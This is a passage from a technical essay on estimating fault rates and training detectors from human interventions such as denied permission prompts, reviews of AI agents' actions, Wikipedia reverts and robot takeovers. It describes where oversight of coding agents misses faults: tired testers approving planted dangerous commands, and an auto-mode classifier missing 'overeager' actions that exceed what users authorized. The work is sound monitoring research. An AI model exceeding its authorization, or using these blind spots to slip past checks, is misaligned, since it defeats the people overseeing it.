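The method works in only one direction, because it can't show what would happen if the detector allowed commands that even lax reviewers denied. Kleinberg and colleagues faced the same limit when they estimated the effect of releasing people whom judges had jailed. They filled in the missing outcomes using similar defendants whom judges had released, which assumes that the judges saw nothing important beyond what was in the records. They report broadly similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden information.

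#### From a range to a single number

Differences between operators can also narrow the range of possible harm rates. Suppose a second operator sees another 200 deletion commands, drawn at random from the same queue. She is less strict and denies only 20. Of the 180 she approves, 16 turn out to be harmful. Her log gives a range from 8% (16 of 200) to 18% (36 of 200). The strict operator's range was 2% to 22%. The true rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 8% and 18%.

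Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give the general rule. If z stands for the operator, then

$$
\max_z P(\text{approved, harmful}\mid z)\;\le\;P(\text{harmful})\;\le\;\min_z\big[P(\text{approved, harmful}\mid z)+P(\text{denied}\mid z)\big].
$$

The rule assumes that chance decides who sees which command and that the operator affects the outcome only by approving or denying. A stronger assumption gives an exact answer. For two operators, it is the difference in harmful approvals divided by the difference in approvals:

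$$
\frac{0.08-0.02}{0.90-0.80}=60\%.
$$

This can't be right, since the possible range ended at 18%. The formula really measures the harm rate among the extra commands that the laxer operator approves, 12 of 20 in this case. To apply it to all commands, a developer has to assume that hidden information doesn't affect both the difference between the operators' decisions and the chance of harm. But operators usually disagree about doubtful commands, which are more dangerous than average. Chen and colleagues themselves consider this assumption often implausible. (The 60% is still useful for deciding whether the laxer operator should be stricter.)

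Both approaches were tested on 10,459 home loans whose repayment was known. The test simulated ten loan officers of different strictness, some of whose decisions depended on information hidden from the model, and deleted the outcomes of rejected applications. Reweighting by the recorded information did about as well as no correction. A classifier trained to minimize the worst-case error within the possible range did better, and its advantage grew as the hidden information became more important. It also beat the exact formula when the stronger assumption was true, perhaps because dividing one small estimated difference by another is unstable.

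These methods suit a team of reviewers or robot operators who take cases from a shared queue. They suit coding agents less well because programmers normally supervise their own agents. A programmer may be strict because she works on a bank's payment system, and then her commands are not comparable with those of a student building a game.

### Trusting cases where experts agree

If every operator denies a certain kind of command, comparing them gives a range of 0% to 100%. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova suggest accepting the experts' judgement in such cases. Their method has three steps:

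1. Train a model to predict the human decision, which the log records for every case.
2. Where the model gives a chance below some cutoff, such as 5%, that people would make the decision that reveals the outcome, use the label that their decision implies.
3. Reweight the remaining cases in the usual way.

For example, the model might predict that fewer than 5% of programmers would let a coding agent run a command that erases the main copy of a project's history. The developer would then label that command harmful without seeing it run.

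The researchers tried this method on reports to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers choose which reports to investigate, and only an investigation can reveal whether the authorities later remove the child from the home. Adding the workers' labels did not change overall accuracy, probably because the workers confidently dismissed very few reports. The method did help on a partly artificial version of the data, but the researchers had built that version so that confident dismissals were always correct.

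Most logs record only one person's decision for each case, so agreement between people has to be estimated. The model may assign high confidence to a prediction only because one worker handled all the calls of a certain kind. *Leveraging Expert Consistency* therefore measures how much each prediction would change if one expert's decisions counted slightly more. If a few experts account for most of the influence, the method does not treat the prediction as evidence that experts agree.

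This check can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. Programmers might all refuse a harmless command because it has an alarming name, and the method would then label it harmful. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors and biases can produce consistency, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out.

The danger is greater if a developer treats people's agreement in approving a command as evidence that it is safe. Anthropic's testers refused the planted command only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, so a rule that labels commands safe at 95% agreement could have passed an obviously dangerous one. Agreement is better evidence when people have shown that they examine the cases and someone has checked a sample of those they agree on.

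### Estimating the missing labels

A developer can use a model to estimate labels for unreviewed cases and train on those estimates instead of discarding the cases. Expectation-maximization uses the current model to estimate the probability that each unlabeled case is faulty, then retrains the model on the known labels and these estimates. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

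Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, adapted the method to medical data in which patients without a test result count as healthy. This resembles a log where unreviewed commands count as safe. Their model also uses the estimated chance that each case would have been reviewed, t̂. For an unreviewed case with a current fault estimate of Q, training chooses a new estimate ŷ that minimizes

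$$
-\big[Q\ln\hat y+(1-Q)\ln(1-\hat y)\big]-Q\ln(1-\hat y\,\hat t).
$$

The part in square brackets keeps ŷ close to Q. The last term lowers ŷ, more strongly when review was likely. For example, suppose two unreviewed commands each have a current estimate of 30%, but the chance of review was 80% for one and 10% for the other. If the model can set each estimate freely, one update lowers them to 24.5% and 29.4%, respectively. This is meant to offset the bias that arises when people review one group's cases more than another's.

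In a simulation where doctors tested a quarter of patients across two groups, treating untested patients as healthy gave a median AUROC of 0.657. Chang and Wiens's expectation-maximization method raised this to 0.787, but leaving out the untested patients gave 0.815. Their method did have a smaller accuracy gap between the groups than leaving those patients out, and its worst AUROC across versions of the simulation was higher, at 0.768 compared with 0.623.

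They also tested it on 5,301 hospital patients, some with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 90% had received the relevant test, so they could hide some results and compare the predictions with the truth. Their method had the best median score of those compared, at 0.620. A model trained on all the true labels reached only 0.633, so there was little room to do better.

The method assumes that the recorded inputs explain both the fault and the decision to review, apart from differences in how people treat different groups. Hidden complaints violate this assumption in the 10,000-command example. The initial model would estimate from the reviewed cases that 60% of routine-looking commands are faulty, and apply that estimate to the 8,900 that nobody reviewed. The correction for the chance of review would help little, since reviewers checked only about 1% of these commands.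 Chang and Wiens note that their method can't learn about cases that have no chance of review.

### Randomizing review

The other remedies are attempts to work out afterwards why some cases got labels. A developer who instead picks cases for review at random knows exactly how likely each case is to be reviewed, and can make sure that the chance is never zero.

In the 10,000-command example, reviewers could check a random 10% of the 8,900 routine-looking commands that drew no complaint, and would expect to find about 3 faults in 890 reviews. Weighting each case by 10 gives an unbiased estimate of about 30 faults. Adding the 60 faults found through complaints gives 90 in 9,000, or 1%. The main drawback is labor, because even 890 reviews find so few faults that the estimate of 30 has a standard error of about 16.

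#### An experiment with customer-service agents

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomized review to find out when it helps. They used τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves a shop's simulated customers. The agent can look up accounts and products, cancel orders and make other changes, and it must follow the shop's rules.

Each time the agent proposed one of these actions, the software randomly either sent it to a reviewer first or ran it immediately, with equal probability. The reviewer, a stronger AI model called GPT-6 Luna, saw the conversation and the rules but could not search the shop's database. It could approve the action, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The researchers ran 2,280 conversations for each of two agents, based on GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, and recorded whether each task succeeded.

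Simply comparing reviewed and unreviewed proposals would give a valid estimate, but a noisy one. The researchers reduced the noise with augmented inverse probability weighting. A model trained on other conversations first predicts the chance of success with review, m₁, and without it, m₀. Each proposal then gets a score:

$$
m_1-m_0+\frac{A}{e}(Y-m_1)-\frac{1-A}{1-e}(Y-m_0).
$$

A is 1 if the proposal was reviewed and 0 otherwise, e is the chance of review, and Y is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Suppose e is 0.5 and the predicted chance of success is 0.7 with review and 0.6 without. For a reviewed proposal, the score is 0.1 + 0.3/0.5 = 0.7 if the task succeeded and 0.1 − 0.7/0.5 = −1.3 if it failed. The average score over many proposals estimates how much review changes the chance of success, though a single score means little. Because the researchers know e, this average is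 correct in expectation even if the predictions are poor. Better predictions make it more precise.

For the GPT-5 nano agent, review improved success on both lookups and changes. It helped with identifying customers, retrieving order details, cancelling orders and changing items, but the evidence was inconclusive for catalog searches and payment changes. For the Claude Haiku 5.5 agent, review had almost no effect on lookups as a whole, though it did help with looking up account details. The value of review therefore depends on the agent as well as the action, and an average over broad categories can hide the actions where review helps.

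These effects assume that a coin flip still decides whether each later proposal is reviewed. To estimate the effect of a consistent policy, such as reviewing every request for order details and nothing else, the researchers used another statistical model with stronger assumptions. They checked it for the GPT-5 nano agent by running nine such policies, with 456 conversations each. The model and the test runs both gave an estimated gain for all nine policies, and the gain measured in the runs fell within the model's 95% interval for eight.

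The researchers repeated the experiment with ToolSandbox, which simulates tasks on a phone. For the GPT-5 nano agent, reviewing calls to a tool that converts a date and time into a timestamp raised the task score by an estimated 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 12.6. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers examined 49 overlapping groups of actions without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Even if review had no effect anywhere, one would expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero. The researchers recommend confirming such results in a new experiment.

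The reviewer in these experiments was a model that examined every proposal it received, and the agents were relatively small. The same design could be used with human reviewers, but they get tired and approve by habit, so the benefits may not carry over.

#### What randomized review can label

Random review partly solves the problem of prevented outcomes. About half of the proposals that a reviewer would have changed ran anyway, so their outcomes were observed. The developer can therefore estimate how often intervening on a certain kind of action was necessary, but not whether any particular intervention was necessary.

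Letting half of all dangerous actions run is reasonable in a simulated shop but not on a real company's servers. The developer could instead randomly select 95% of risky-looking commands and 5% of routine-looking ones for review, as long as the software records each command's chance of selection. The estimates remain valid but become less precise as these chances approach 0 or 1.

To learn whether commands are faulty, the developer only needs every command to have some chance of review, so the software can send all the most dangerous ones to a reviewer. If the developer also wants to learn what would happen without review, some commands have to skip it. That experiment can be limited to actions that are easy to undo, or to a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm.

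## Training a fault detector on impure labels

A detector trained to distinguish denied commands from approved ones estimates how likely people are to deny a command. If it gives a command a score of 4%, users deny about 4% of similar commands. The chance that the command is dangerous may be much higher, because people approve most of the dangerous commands they see, or much lower, because they also deny harmless ones. A developer who knows how often people make each mistake can convert the score into the probability that the command is dangerous.

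### Correcting for missed faults

In the simplest case, the operator misses some faults but never objects to a good action. Every action she objects to is therefore a fault, but the large remainder of her log contains both faults and good actions. Training on such data is called learning from positive and unlabeled examples.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that the detector's scores are then too low by a constant factor. If x is the input, such as the text of a command, and c is the catch rate, an intervention requires both a fault and an operator who catches it:

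$$P(I\mid x)=P(F\mid x)\,P(I\mid F,x)=c\,P(F\mid x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(F\mid x)=\frac{P(I\mid x)}{c}.$$

The derivation assumes that the operator is equally likely to catch every fault, whatever it looks like. A score of 4% means a 24% chance of a fault if the operator catches 17% of faults, but an 80% chance if the operator catches only 5%. Anthropic's testers refused a planted command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

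Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the order of the scores. A developer who only wants to send the 100 most suspicious commands to a reviewer can therefore use the raw scores. The correction matters when the developer needs a probability, for example to decide whether a command is risky enough to block.

If the catch rate varies, even the order can be wrong. Suppose users see most file deletions early in a session and most deployment commands after 50 prompts. A deletion that scores 4% has a 24% chance of being dangerous, but a deployment that scores 3% has a 60% chance. To correct for this, the developer can include the operator's state z, such as the number of prompts she has already answered, and divide by the catch rate for that state:

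$$P(F\mid x)=\frac{P(I\mid x,z)}{c(z)}.$$

This works if z affects what she notices but provides no further information about which commands are dangerous.

The catch rate also depends on the fault. Most programmers would recognize a command that deletes their home folder more easily than one that sends a password to an unfamiliar server. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) calls this situation particularly challenging, because existing methods either need an estimate of each fault's chance of getting a label or make overly restrictive assumptions.

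#### Estimating the catch rate from the log

Elkan and Noto propose estimating c by averaging the detector's scores over known faults that it did not train on. They tried this on artificial data with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, where only 20% of the positives had labels. Using 20 labeled points, they estimated c at 0.193, close to the true value of 0.2.

However, their proof assumes that the input identifies each known fault with certainty. Suppose users catch 17% of dangerous commands, and the ones they catch have, judging by their text alone, an average 60% chance of being dangerous. The average score on those caught commands is then 0.17 × 0.6, or about 10%, and dividing by 10% instead of 17% makes every fault probability about 1.7 times too high. This is a problem for coding agents because the same deletion can be harmless in one project and disastrous in another.

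The developer can also use the catch rate during training. Elkan and Noto include each unlabeled example twice, once as a positive with weight w and once as a negative with weight 1 − w, where

$$w=\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{P(I\mid x)}{1-P(I\mid x)}.$$

At a catch rate of 17%, an approved command with a score of 4% counts as 20% dangerous and 80% safe. Both methods need scores that are accurate as probabilities. Logistic regression usually produces them, but many other classifiers need calibration.

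### Correcting for false alarms as well

People also deny harmless commands. If a is the false-alarm rate, interventions come from two sources:

$$P(I\mid x)=c\,P(F\mid x)+a\,[1-P(F\mid x)],\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(F\mid x)=\frac{P(I\mid x)-a}{c-a}.$$

For permission prompts, we can use the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% and take the 3% denial rate in production as the false-alarm rate, since nearly all real commands are probably harmless. A score of 4% then means a fault probability of (0.04 − 0.03)/(0.136 − 0.03), or about 10%. Ignoring false alarms would give 29%.

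Dividing by 0.106 multiplies any error in the score by more than nine. If users deny 5% of such commands instead of 4%, the fault probability is 19%, about twice as high. Errors in the false-alarm rate matter almost as much. With a score of 4%, the fault probability is 14% if the false-alarm rate is 2.5%, and 5% if it is 3.5%. An error of half a percentage point is plausible, since the two rates come from different people doing different work.

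A score below 3% gives a negative probability, and a score above 13.6% gives one over 100%. Either result is a sign that the detector's score is wrong or that the assumed rates don't fit that kind of command.

### Correcting the training loss

Instead of converting the scores afterwards, a developer can change what the detector learns. Training normally minimizes a loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. Let ℓ_F be the penalty for a prediction if the command is dangerous and ℓ_N the penalty if it is safe. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derive a replacement that is correct on average. In terms of the catch rate and false-alarm rate, it is

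$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{denied:}\quad & \frac{(1-a)\,\ell_F-(1-c)\,\ell_N}{c-a}\\[4pt]
\text{approved:}\quad & \frac{c\,\ell_N-a\,\ell_F}{c-a}
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the detector predicts a 10% chance of danger. With the usual logarithmic loss, the penalty should be 2.30 for a dangerous command and 0.11 for a safe one. At the rates above, the corrected penalty is about 20.2 for a denied command and −0.52 for an approved one. Users deny 13.6% of dangerous commands, so the average penalty for a dangerous command is 0.136 × 20.2 − 0.864 × 0.52, which is 2.30. The same calculation for safe commands gives 0.11. The corrected penalties are therefore right on average, even though nobody knows which commands were dangerous.

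The cost is that training needs much more data. The main term in Natarajan and colleagues' bound on the error from limited data is proportional to 1/(c − a). For many models this term shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so offsetting a factor of 9.4 takes about 89 times as many. (This is a worst-case bound, and the real cost may be lower.)

Negative penalties can also cause trouble because the proof requires a bounded loss, and the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. A large neural network could memorize the approved commands and give each a probability near zero, which would push the total penalty towards minus infinity. Capping the loss prevents this, as does training normally and correcting the scores afterwards.

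A developer who only needs a yes-or-no answer can use a simpler method. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the best classifier for clean labels also minimizes a weighted error on the noisy ones. For permission prompts, errors on denied commands would get a weight of 0.917 and errors on approved commands a weight of 0.083. This is the same as calling a command dangerous when its raw score exceeds 8.3%, which is halfway between the denial rates for safe and dangerous commands.

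On one artificial dataset, their methods were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted. The permission log is harder in one respect, because 86% of its dangerous commands are mislabeled.

### When correction is hopeless

If operators are as likely to intervene on good actions as on faults, their interventions don't help distinguish the two, and the formula divides by zero. The correction becomes unreliable well before that. If a tired operator's catch rate is 5% and her false-alarm rate is still 3%, the formula multiplies errors in the score by 50. A score of 4% then gives a fault probability of 50%, and a score of 4.5% gives 75%. If the false-alarm rate exceeds the catch rate, the actions most likely to be faults get the lowest raw scores.

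The formula is also a poor way to estimate how many commands are dangerous overall. In the earlier example, with 200 dangerous commands among 100,000, the denial rate is 3.00% and the false-alarm rate is 2.98%. The only sign of the dangerous commands is that difference of 0.02 percentage points, and measuring the false-alarm rate precisely enough to detect it would mean judging about three million commands. Judging 10,000 random commands and counting the dangerous ones would be far easier, and there should be about 20 of them.

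Correction also fails if the rates vary with the command in ways the developer hasn't measured. Users might deny nearly every command containing the word "delete", whether or not it is dangerous. If the developer corrected for this with a single false-alarm rate for all commands, the detector would still treat "delete" as a sign of danger, and more data from the same users would make it more confident.

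In *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026) replace the fixed rates with a small neural network that predicts the true label from the noisy label and features of the case. The network could learn, for example, that denials of deletion commands are often false alarms. Training it requires cases with both a noisy and a true label. Their clean data has only true labels, so they train another model to imitate the noisy ones. A developer who audits a log already has both labels for the audited commands and could skip that step.

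Rare faults would be a greater obstacle. In their main experiments, 5,000 of 50,000 training images had clean labels, or about 500 per class in the ten-class dataset, but a random sample of 5,000 commands from the permission example would contain only about ten dangerous ones. No method of this kind helps with actions on which nobody had a chance to intervene.

### Measuring the error rates with an audit

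An audit sample can provide both rates. It consists of cases drawn at random with known probability, which people judge carefully without knowing whether the operator intervened. An audit of denied commands alone gives their purity but not the catch rate, because it misses the faults that users approved.

In the example with 200 dangerous commands, an audit of 2,950 random commands would find about six, of which users would have denied about one. That is far too few to estimate a catch rate. The developer can do better by auditing suspicious commands more often. Suppose an existing detector selects 2,000 approved commands that contain 150 of the 173 dangerous ones users approved:

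| Group | Commands | Dangerous | Share audited | Dangerous commands found, on average | Each one found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 3,000 | 27 | 1 in 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Approved, suspicious | 2,000 | 150 | 1 in 2 | 75 | 2 |
| Approved, not suspicious | 95,000 | 23 | 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 100 |

This audit also covers 2,950 commands, but it reduces the standard error of the estimated total from about 81 to about 50. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the last group. About 80% of such audits would find no dangerous commands there and put the total near 177. The rest would usually find one and put the total near 277. Skipping the last group would make the estimate look more precise, but it would always miss the faults that neither users nor the detector flagged.

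#### Testing the detector

Testing a detector fairly also requires an audit. Suppose a perfect detector flags exactly the 200 dangerous commands. If the developer scores it against users' denials, only 27 of its 200 alarms look correct, and it seems to miss 2,973 of the 3,000 denied commands. A detector that had learned to imitate users would score much higher, even though it would be worse at identifying dangerous commands.

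*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows that common performance measures are biased on positive-unlabeled data, and that a developer can correct them by using the share of unlabeled cases that are really positive. An audit can supply that share. The correction also works when some of the positive labels are wrong.

### When auditors make mistakes too

Auditors also make mistakes, and having an expert judge every audited case may cost too much. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a method for audits in which the expert judges only some cases. It uses three layers of information:

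- An automated score for every case.
- Labels from ordinary reviewers for a random sample.
- An expert's decision for a random part of that sample.

Chew and Williams use the expert's decisions to correct the other reviewers' labels, then use the corrected labels to correct the automated scores. Using only the expert's decisions would be safe, but it would waste the other reviewers' work. Treating the reviewers' labels as true would carry their mistakes into the result.

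Let ĝ be the predicted chance of a fault from the automated score and other recorded facts. Once reviewers have labeled a case, a second model uses their labels as well to make a better prediction, μ̂. R is 1 if the case was audited and V is 1 if the expert judged it, with known probabilities π and ρ. A is the expert's decision, 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise. The two corrections are

$$
\begin{aligned}
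\hat M &= \hat\mu+\frac{V}{\rho}\,(A-\hat\mu)\\
\tilde Y &= \hat g+\frac{R}{\pi}\,(\hat M-\hat g)
\end{aligned}
$$

This is the same kind of weighting that Sawarni and colleagues used for randomized review, applied twice. Suppose ĝ is 0.1, and the audit selects 10% of cases. Two reviewers call a command dangerous, which raises the prediction to 0.8, and the expert has a 25% chance of judging it. The final value is then:

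- 7.1 if the expert doesn't judge the command.
- 15.1 if the expert calls it dangerous.
- −24.9 if the expert calls it safe.

For a command outside the audit, the value is 0.1. These values are useless as labels for individual commands, but their average over the whole log is an unbiased estimate of the share of commands that are dangerous, even if both prediction models are poor. To estimate the catch rate, a developer can divide the sum of the values for denied commands by the sum for all commands.

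Chew and Williams tested the method by using it to estimate how strongly a feature predicts the label. It reduced root mean squared error by 17% in an easy simulation and 10% in a realistic one, compared with using only the expert's decisions. In a hard simulation, with a weak automated score, unreliable reviewers and few expert decisions, it reduced the error by only about 1%. The reduction was 15% on about 116,000 Wikipedia discussion comments labeled for personal attacks, although the labels treated as true came from a separate panel of crowdworkers.

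In these tests, the 95% confidence intervals based on the majority vote of two reviewers never contained the true value, because both reviewers tended to get the same difficult cases wrong.

The results are less clear for estimating a simple share, such as the share of commands that are dangerous. In the realistic simulation, the majority vote had a slightly smaller typical error than Chew and Williams's method, but the majority vote's 95% intervals contained the true value only 57% of the time. About 43% of the simulated cases were positive, so these tests don't show how either method handles very rare faults.

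The method needs recorded selection probabilities, and it cannot correct the expert's own mistakes. The expert also has to see some cases on which the reviewers agree, or the reviewers' shared errors will go unnoticed. Chew and Williams suggest auditing 10–20% of cases and sending 10–25% of those to the expert. When faults are rare, auditing suspicious cases more often would again be better.

### The test sets for Anthropic's auto mode

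Anthropic's tests of auto mode from March 2026 show how difficult it is to assess a detector with faults that people happened to notice. The company used three test sets:

| Test set | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real commands and other actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real "overeager" actions, which exceeded what the user had authorized | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

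Anthropic treats the 0.4% as a false-alarm rate, but does not say whether anyone checked that the 10,000 actions were harmless. If some were dangerous, blocking them was correct.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to real use, but it rests on very few cases. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion p in a sample of n, is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

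with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 9 of 52, this gives roughly 9% to 30%. Narrowing the uncertainty to about three points either way would take around 600 confirmed cases.

Even this range may be optimistic for new cases, because Anthropic also used the 52 actions to design the classifier, which the interval does not account for. Anthropic tuned a fast first stage on these actions, and found that the classifier performed worse on them when it could read the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions.

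A more basic problem is that the set of 52 actions includes only those someone denied or flagged, so it leaves out faults that nobody noticed. The classifier may miss faults like these more often.

The planted-command experiment shows how large this effect can be, because the researchers knew every command was dangerous. According to Anthropic's counts, auto mode missed 6 of the 143 commands that testers refused (4%) and 110 of the 910 that they approved (12%). A test set of only the refused commands would have given a miss rate of 4%, when the true rate was 11%. The miss rate measured on real overeager actions may be biased by a different amount, but collecting more cases in the same way would not remove the bias.

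The overlap between two detectors can be used to estimate how many faults both missed, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching and marking animals twice. This method assumes that the two detectors' catches are independent. Of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, testers caught 143, auto mode caught 937, and both caught 137. From these catches, the method estimates a total of 143 × 937/137, or about 978 commands, including 35 that both missed. They actually both missed 110. The estimate is too low because testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands.

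Artificial attacks don't depend on anyone noticing a real fault, and they are easy to produce in large numbers. The 95% interval for the data-leak test is narrow, at about 4% to 7%, but it covers only the kinds of attack that the researchers thought to generate. Finding real faults that nobody noticed requires auditing a random sample of actions that the classifier allowed and nobody flagged.

### Wikipedia's reverts

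Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers revert, or undo, edits they think are harmful. Each revert is an intervention that a developer can use to label the edit as harmful. ORES, a service run by the Wikimedia Foundation, provides models that score new edits so that volunteers know which ones to check.

*ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020) describes how developers also asked volunteers to label edits directly. The labeling tool hides who made each edit, to reduce bias against certain users. When the developers planned these models, volunteers wanted to distinguish deliberate vandalism from honest mistakes, because newcomers who make mistakes need help. The tool therefore lets volunteers record damage and good faith separately. A revert does not show whether the volunteer saw the edit as vandalism or an honest mistake.

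Halfaker and Geiger don't report how often reverts agreed with these labels. Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli (2017), in *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata*, did compare reverts with direct judgements. They studied Wikidata, a database that is also open to anyone and uses ORES. From 500,000 human edits, they sampled several groups and judged the edits themselves:

| Group | Edits in group | Judged | Good | Honest mistake | Vandalism |
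|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted edits by trusted users | 1,188 | 100 | 93 | 7 | 0 |
| Reverted merges of two entries | 38 | 38 | 17 | 21 | 0 |
| Other reverted edits by ordinary users | 622 | 100 | 8 | 24 | 68 |
| Other unreverted edits by ordinary users | 21,838 | 98 | 94 | 3 | 1 |

Of the reverted edits by ordinary users, 92% were damaging and 68% were vandalism. For trusted users, the figures were 7% and 0%. Labeling every reverted edit in the table as damaging would have produced labels that were only about 37% pure, so the researchers labeled only the 622 reverts in the third row as vandalism.

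The table also gives a rough catch rate. About 572 of the 622 reverted edits were damaging. If 4 of every 98 unreverted edits were also damaging, volunteers missed about 890 damaging edits and caught about 39%. This estimate depends on just four edits, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 21% to 62%. The false-alarm rate was about 0.2%, so a correction would multiply errors by about 2.6, compared with more than nine for permission prompts.

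Using only the purest kind of revert as a label misses some vandalism. Sarabadani and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 86% of edits undone with the "rollback" button were vandalism, compared with 62% for the "restore" function. However, volunteers had used rollback for only 63% of the edits that Sarabadani and colleagues labeled as vandalism. A detector trained on rollbacks alone would learn to treat the other 37% as acceptable.

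#### How the labels affected the test

When the researchers tested their detector against revert-based labels, it found 89% of the edits labeled vandalism while selecting about 2% of all edits for review. They then judged edits from a new sample of 10,000 and found 17 cases of vandalism, all among the 100 highest-scoring edits, so reviewing 1% of the sample would have caught them all. The researchers suggest that the detector looked worse in the first test because some good edits had been labeled vandalism.

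The second test is less conclusive than it appears. The researchers judged all the reverted edits and the highest-scoring ones, but only 100 from each lower range of scores. Finding no vandalism among 100 low-scoring edits is consistent with a rate of up to about 3%. If thousands of edits had low scores, the researchers could have missed many cases of vandalism.

The detector also relied heavily on who made an edit. Its average precision was 0.014 without information about the user and 0.403 with it. Part of this gain may be circular, because the labeling rule never marked a trusted user's edit as vandalism. Sarabadani and colleagues acknowledge that the model is strongly biased against anonymous and new users, regardless of the quality of their work.

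Halfaker and Geiger describe a test for this bias. They rescored Wikipedia edits as if anonymous users had made them all. One type of model then flagged nearly every edit as damaging, while another still distinguished good edits from bad. A developer could similarly rescore a coding agent's commands after changing only the user's recorded experience.

#### Checking disagreements

*ORES-Inspect* (Levonian, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that helps Wikipedia editors find the model's mistakes. It shows edits that the model classified as damaging but nobody reverted within a year, and edits that the model classified as harmless but somebody reverted. Editors can find errors much faster this way than by random sampling, and can check whether the model treats a particular group, such as newcomers, unfairly. But they can't use the tool to measure the overall catch rate, because it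 never shows damaging edits that both the model and the volunteers missed.

ORES also influences the labels that later models learn from. Levonian and colleagues note that its scores directly affect how likely volunteers are to revert an edit. Volunteers look more closely at edits the model flags, so they catch a larger share of the faults in those edits than in others. A new detector trained on these reverts would tend to miss the same kinds of faults as the old model. To avoid this, a developer should log each score and whether the reviewer saw it, and keep auditing a random sample of edits the model didn't flag.

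## Training a robot on its operators' corrections

An operator who takes over a robot shows both that something was wrong and what to do instead, so a developer can train the robot's policy to copy her. A denied command or a reverted edit shows only that something was wrong.

### Why copying demonstrations drifts

Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to train a policy on human actions. People demonstrate a task from start to finish, and the policy learns to predict what they did in each situation. Small errors can lead the policy into situations the demonstrations didn't cover, where further errors are more likely.

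Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy picks the wrong action in a share ε of the situations that the expert encounters. If J(π) is the policy's total cost and J(π*) the expert's, then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon .$$

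T is squared because a mistake can happen at any step and, in the worst case, ruin all the steps after it. A 30-second task with 20 actions per second has 600 steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 360 out of a possible 600. In many tasks the extra cost grows more slowly, but in some it grows with the square of T.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

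1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy attempt the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

The policy thus learns how to act in the situations that its own mistakes create. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

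$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1).$$

Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations visited during training, and O(1) is a constant that doesn't grow with T. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If she can always recover within about five steps, u is about 5, and the middle term is 5 × 600 × 0.001 = 3. If a mistake is irreversible, such as dropping a glass, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

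### HG-DAgger: the operator decides when to take over

Step 3 is a lot of work for people. An operator would have to label 600 situations for a single 30-second run, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020). The operator's labels may also be poor, because people need to see how a car responds in order to steer it well (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, *HG-DAgger*). In DAgger's simplest form, the expert's steering never reaches the car. In another version, a weighted coin toss decides at every step whether the expert or the policy is in control, which feels to the expert like a delay in the steering.

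HG-DAgger (the HG stands for "human-gated") lets the policy drive until the operator considers the situation unsafe. She then takes over, brings the car back to safety and keeps control until she chooses to return it. The training data from round i are

$$D_i=\{(o_t,a_t): \text{the operator is in control at time } t\},$$

where o_t is what the policy can observe and a_t is her action. The policy learns to copy these actions along with the original demonstrations, and the developer discards what the robot did on its own. This assumes that the operator notices danger in time and that her corrections are worth copying. Kelly and colleagues warn against using the method where people can't quickly recognize unsafe situations and react to them.

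The researchers tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. In about 5,000 recorded steps, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the behavioral cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers acknowledge that these numbers are too small to prove much. In simulation, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy had control more of the time. The researchers suspect that the apparent delay in the steering made the human's labels worse.

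The timing of takeovers was also useful. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers measured how much these disagreed at each takeover. They averaged the last quarter of these measurements to get a threshold for "doubt". In simulation, the trained policy had 12 times as many collisions per meter when it started above the threshold as when it started below it.

### Weighting the frames: intervention-weighted regression and Sirius

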